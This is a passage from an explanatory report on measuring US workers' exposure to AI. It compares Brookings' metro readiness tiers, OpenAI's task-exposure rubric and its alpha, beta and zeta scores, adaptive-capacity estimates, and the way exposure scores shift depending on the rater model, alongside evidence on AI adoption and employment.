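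In July 2026, the nonprofit Opportunity@Work (2026) announced an AI Readiness Lab with Brookings to help regions protect career pathways. In the lab's name, "readiness" refers to preparing for AI's effects on workers, which the metro tiers don't measure.

Muro and Methkupally do connect the two. In Route Fifty's *Usual cities dominate AI readiness, but more are rising* (2025), Methkupally says that more adoption will bring more disruption. Work Shift, a news outlet covering education and work, reports that both worry places with little AI might avoid some short-term disruption but miss the benefits. The expectation that these places will avoid some disruption is reasonable where disruption comes from local employers adopting AI early, but less so once any employer can buy AI. Muro and Liu expected ready-made applications to eventually reach even the least AI-oriented communities. For example,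 a payroll office in Bakersfield can buy software from San Jose without any AI researchers nearby.

A state official who used the readiness tiers to decide where to retrain workers could therefore send retraining money to Austin and overlook Bakersfield. Someone using Webb's scores to choose a site for an AI research center could mistakenly pick Bakersfield over Austin.

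## 2024 to 2026: OpenAI's task ratings and workers' capacity to adapt

For its work on generative AI, Brookings replaced Webb's patent scores with ratings from OpenAI. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues judged how much time a large language model, the kind of AI behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, could save a worker on each task in O\*NET.

### The rubric and the three scores

A task counts as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes, with no loss of quality. The rubric has three main ratings:

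- E0, no exposure: the model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- E1, direct exposure: ChatGPT alone could halve the time.
- E2, exposure with added software: ChatGPT alone couldn't halve the time, but software built on top of the model could. Tasks that need image tools also go here.

Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and say they chose it because raters would find it easy to interpret.

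They collected two sets of ratings. People who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI rated O\*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities and some of its tasks, while the researchers rated the clearly physical activities. The raters mostly didn't know which occupations an activity belonged to. An early version of GPT-4 rated all 19,265 tasks, each paired with its occupation. Humans and GPT-4 gave the same rating about two-thirds of the time.

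Each occupation then gets three scores. Alpha is the share of tasks with direct exposure, beta adds half the share of tasks that need extra software, and zeta adds that whole share. Suppose a job has ten equally important tasks, of which three have direct exposure, four need extra software and three have no exposure. Its alpha is 0.3, beta is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, and zeta is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. In the actual scores, core tasks count twice as much as supplemental ones.

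Brookings used beta, the middle score. A job with ten tasks scores 0.5 if ChatGPT would need added software to halve the time each task takes, so a beta of 0.5 doesn't always mean that half the tasks are exposed, although people commonly read it that way.

### Why Brookings' figures were higher than OpenAI's

In October 2024, Kinder, de Souza Briggs and colleagues reported in *Generative AI, the American worker, and the future of work* that more than 30% of workers could see at least half of their occupation's tasks disrupted, and about 85% could see at least a tenth disrupted. Computing, business, finance, engineering and law had high exposure, and manual work had the least. Registered nurses and elementary school teachers could save substantial time on about a third of their tasks.

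About 36% of women, but only 25% of men, have jobs in which generative AI could halve the time spent on half of their tasks. Women hold most of the nearly 19 million jobs in office and administrative support. Kinder and colleagues also used OpenAI's estimates of how likely GPT-4 was to complete each task without human oversight. They labeled tasks that scored high on both this measure and time savings "more likely to automate", and office and administrative support was one of five fields with many such tasks.

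The headline figures are higher than those of Eloundou and colleagues, who estimated that 19% of workers had at least half their tasks exposed and 80% had at least a tenth. The main reason appears to be that the headline figures use GPT-4's ratings of tasks, while Eloundou and colleagues present human ratings as their primary results. Kinder and colleagues mention both sets of ratings in their appendix without saying which they used for the headline, but they attribute the figures for women (36%) and men (25%) to GPT-4's ratings. Since women are slightly under half of the workforce, these average about 30%, which matches the headline figure, so that figure probably comes from GPT-4's ratings too.

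Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, provide a check by calculating how many workers score above 0.5 on GPT-4's ratings under different weights for tasks that need added software. The table shows their results, converted to percentages, beside the human ratings of Eloundou and colleagues.

| Score | Weight on tasks needing added software | Workers at half their tasks, human ratings | Workers above 0.5, GPT-4 ratings |
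|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0 | 2.4% | About 4% |
| Beta | 0.5 | 18.6% | 27.7% |
| Zeta | 1 | 49.6% | About 57% |

Switching from human to GPT-4 ratings therefore accounts for most of the gap between 19% and 30%. The rest could come from different employment data or from how Brookings treated occupations scoring exactly 0.5. Both publications drew on the same rating exercise, so the higher figure doesn't mean that exposure grew by half in the 18 months between them.

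The choice of weight affects the results even more than the choice of rater. With GPT-4's ratings, raising the weight from 0 to 1 increases the number of workers with exposure scores above 0.5 from 5.5 million to 74.1 million. Mouchel and colleagues point out that no data can determine the right weight, because it depends on how much to count software that doesn't exist yet.

OpenAI's Pamela Mishkin, one of the four authors of *GPTs are GPTs*, gave Brookings data and advice. Microsoft, Google, NVIDIA and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, funded the work. The results are worth checking because companies that profit from AI helped pay for the analysis and OpenAI produced its ratings. Outsiders can check them because OpenAI published its scores.

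### What the metro percentages measure

In February 2025, Brookings' *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts* applied the scores to counties and metro areas. Exposure was 43% in San Jose and 31% in Las Vegas, compared with 35% for metropolitan areas as a whole and 30% for the rest of the country. It was also high in San Francisco, Durham, New York and Washington, but low in Toledo, which had the highest automation potential of the large metros in January 2019.

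It is unclear what these percentages measure. According to the text of Brookings' article, generative AI could change at least half the tasks of 43% of San Jose's workers. The method note instead describes an employment-weighted average, which would make 0.43 the average score of a San Jose job. The share of workers with scores of at least one half could then be quite different from 43%.

The numbers fit the method note better. Most jobs are in metropolitan areas, so a metro figure of 35% and a nonmetro figure of 30% imply a national figure of about 34%. That matches GPT-4's average beta across occupations, which was 0.34, whereas the October report's figures for women and men imply a threshold share of only about 30%. The ranking of places may well be right either way, but "43% of workers" probably misdescribes the measure.

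### How adaptive capacity works

Exposure scores don't show which workers would cope worst with losing a job. In January 2026, *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues) added a second score to measure this. Sam Manning, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, had also co-written the OpenAI paper. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) gives the full method and covers 356 occupations and 95.9% of the workforce.

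Four components make up an occupation's adaptive capacity:

- Savings, measured as the median worker's liquid wealth minus unsecured debt. Home, business and vehicle equity don't count.
- Skill transferability, or how closely the occupation's skills match those of other jobs.
- Local density, or how many workers per square mile there are in the areas where people in the occupation live.
- Age, measured as the share of workers aged 55 or older, which lowers the score.

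The skill component gives more weight to large and growing occupations:

Tᵢ = Σⱼ Eⱼ(1 + gⱼ)sᵢⱼ / Σⱼ Eⱼ(1 + gⱼ)

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the skills of occupations i and j, Eⱼ is current employment in occupation j, and gⱼ is its projected growth from 2024 to 2034. Manning and Aguirre standardize the four components, average them with equal weights and convert the result to a percentile. An occupation at the 75th percentile has more adaptive capacity than the occupations of 75% of workers.

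The paper counts an occupation as highly exposed if it is in the top quarter by beta, which means a score of at least 46%. Of the 37.1 million workers in these occupations, 26.5 million are in ones with above-median capacity to adapt, 6.1 million are in ones in the bottom quarter for capacity, and 4.5 million are in between. About 86% of the 6.1 million are women.

| Occupation | Exposure | Adaptive capacity (percentile) | Workers |
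|---|---|---|---|
| Web and digital interface designers | 68% | 100 | 111,000 |
| Computer and information systems managers | 56% | 99 | 646,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30 | 965,000 |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| Office clerks, general | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries, except legal, medical and executive | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |

The 37.1 million workers are the top quarter by exposure, a group that would contain about a quarter of workers however capable AI is. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how many jobs AI could transform. How these workers divide by capacity to adapt is more informative. If exposure and capacity were unrelated, about 9.3 million of them would be in the bottom quarter for capacity and 18.6 million above the median. The actual split is more favorable because the two scores have a correlation of 0.50, driven mostly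 by savings.

All 6.1 million workers are in ten occupations, and more than two-thirds are office clerks or general secretaries. The total therefore depends on which side of the cut-off a few large occupations fall. Receptionists are just outside the bottom quarter. Raising the cut-off to slightly above the 30th percentile would add them and three smaller occupations, bringing the total to about 7.4 million.

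The share of workers in these vulnerable occupations varies little from place to place. It was between 3.1% and 5.2% in 90% of the 927 areas Manning and Aguirre studied. College towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, had some of the highest shares, because universities and governments employ many clerks. San Jose had a lower share, at 2.9%.

The January figures also seem to use the human ratings, unlike those of October 2024. Interpreters score 82% in both Manning and Aguirre's table and the human ratings. The top quarter starts at 46% in the January figures, but it should start above 50% on GPT-4's ratings if 27.7% of workers score above 50% on them. An occupation's score may therefore differ between the two reports because the rater changed.

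Manning and colleagues acknowledge that workers in the same occupation differ greatly, and that their evidence comes mostly from local layoffs. A payroll clerk who loses a job when one employer closes can apply for similar work elsewhere. If AI reduces demand for payroll clerks, bookkeepers and secretaries together, similar work will be much harder to find. The skill formula accounts for this only to the extent that the growth projections reflect it.

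### Workers without degrees

In *How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs* (April 2026), Heck, Muro and colleagues studied the 70 million workers who have skills but no four-year degree. They found that 15.6 million of them worked in occupations highly exposed to AI. Nearly 11 million of these workers were in "Gateway" jobs, such as customer service, from which people have often moved into better-paid work. About half of the routes from Gateway jobs to higher-paid ones were highly exposed.

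Heck and colleagues used OpenAI's ratings indirectly, through "observed exposure", a measure from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. A task scores above zero only if people use Claude for it often enough and GPT-4 rated it at least 0.5 in 2023. The score is higher when people hand the task over to Claude than when they work on it with Claude. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* reports that about 44% of tasks fall below the 0.5 cut-off, so they score zero however much people use Claude for them.

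The change of measure affects the count of workers who have both high exposure and low capacity to adapt. Heck and colleagues count 3.5 million such workers without degrees and say they make up 67% of the group, which implies a total of about 5.2 million, compared with the January estimate of 6.1 million.

### Would a different model give different scores?

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave newer models the OpenAI rubric and the same task descriptions. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, the exposed share of the average job's tasks ranged from 14% to 51% across GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini ranked them much lower.

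The choice of model also affected estimates of AI's effect on employment. With one model's scores, counties with more exposure had significantly lower employment. With another's, the estimate was positive but not statistically significant. In *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026), Yin overstates the second result by describing it as predicting employment gains. She recommends continuing to use exposure scores but reporting a range from several methods.

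Occupations' rankings may be more reliable than their absolute scores, which would help the January report because it relies on quarters of the ranking. Mouchel and colleagues gave seven open models news articles, research and workplace information to consult while rating the tasks. After they adjusted the results to match Claude use, their ranking of occupations had a correlation of 0.91 with GPT-4's. But Northwestern University reports that the rankings in Yin and colleagues' study barely correlated. Mouchel and colleagues averaged several models, which could explain some of the difference.

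Much of the agreement between rankings may be about manual work. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scored occupations by how well AI could learn their tasks through reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. The scores' correlation with beta was 0.91 to 0.92, depending on which model did the rating, but it fell to between 0.38 and 0.43 when the comparison left out tasks that AI could not physically do. The measures agree much less on office jobs, where Brookings most needs a reliable ranking.

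### Old scores and physical work

The ratings describe what seemed possible in early 2023. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) estimate that the leading models' capabilities had since risen by 26% on an index that combines many benchmarks. Kinder and colleagues had warned that their data left out future models, but Brookings still used the same scores in January 2026.

Newer ratings are higher in some respects and lower in others, however. Mouchel and colleagues updated the rubric to assume a 2026 system that can browse the web and use office software. Without the extra information, their seven models put 52.8% of workers above 0.5. The share fell to 29.9% with that information and to 23% after the adjustment to Claude use. Most of the models found more direct exposure than GPT-4 had, but all of them counted fewer tasks as exposed through additional software. Some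 scores changed a lot, with paralegals rising from 0.53 to 0.86 and court reporters falling from 0.96 to 0.21.

The rubric covers only language models and software built on them, so a warehouse task that a robot could do may still score zero. Kinder and colleagues wrote that generative AI would barely affect blue-collar work, barring breakthroughs in robotics. The February article was less careful when it concluded that communities hit hardest by earlier automation looked "most insulated from the risks of AI". Toledo's low score is good evidence that chatbots will affect fewer jobs there, but it doesn't show how many jobs robots could affect.

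### Exposure compared with actual use and employment

People tend to use AI more in occupations with higher scores. Manning and Aguirre cite a correlation of about 0.67 between OpenAI's scores and AI adoption in survey data. Mouchel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between the scores and Claude use, though that figure is partly circular because Anthropic's measure incorporates GPT-4's ratings.

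The scores are much worse at distinguishing among tasks that AI could plausibly do. Mouchel and colleagues took pairs of tasks, one with recorded Claude use and one without, and checked how often the used task had the higher score. GPT-4's ratings achieved 0.77 across all tasks, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Among tasks that GPT-4 had rated 0.5 or higher, they achieved only 0.54.

*Beyond Exposure* (Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found that exposure alone explained 14% of the differences in AI adoption between occupations. An index of comparative advantage, which also considers what AI costs its users, explained almost 60%. A correlation of 0.67 would mean exposure explained about 45%, so estimates of exposure's predictive power vary widely with the data and the model.

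The evidence on employment is mixed. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who used payroll records and found that employment fell more for young workers in highly exposed occupations. But *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), which uses OpenAI's scores, finds that the decline in exposed jobs began before ChatGPT's release. Researchers who start their comparison in late 2022 could therefore mistake an existing trend for an effect of AI.

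Brookings and the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, first published a broader test in October 2025. They measured how quickly the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release and compared that pace with earlier periods, including the spread of the internet. They also checked whether workers were leaving the occupations with the highest OpenAI scores. They found no discernible disruption in the labor market as a whole. That result is compatible with losses among young workers, who are too small a group to change the overall mix much.

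Counting jobs can also miss changes in how people move between them. Ahn and Carollo (2026) combined OpenAI's exposure scores with data on AI adoption in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*. They reported that job-finding and job-switching rates had fallen more since language models arrived for workers with high exposure and high adoption than for other workers. Workers in the high-exposure, high-adoption group had also become more likely to change what they did within the same job.
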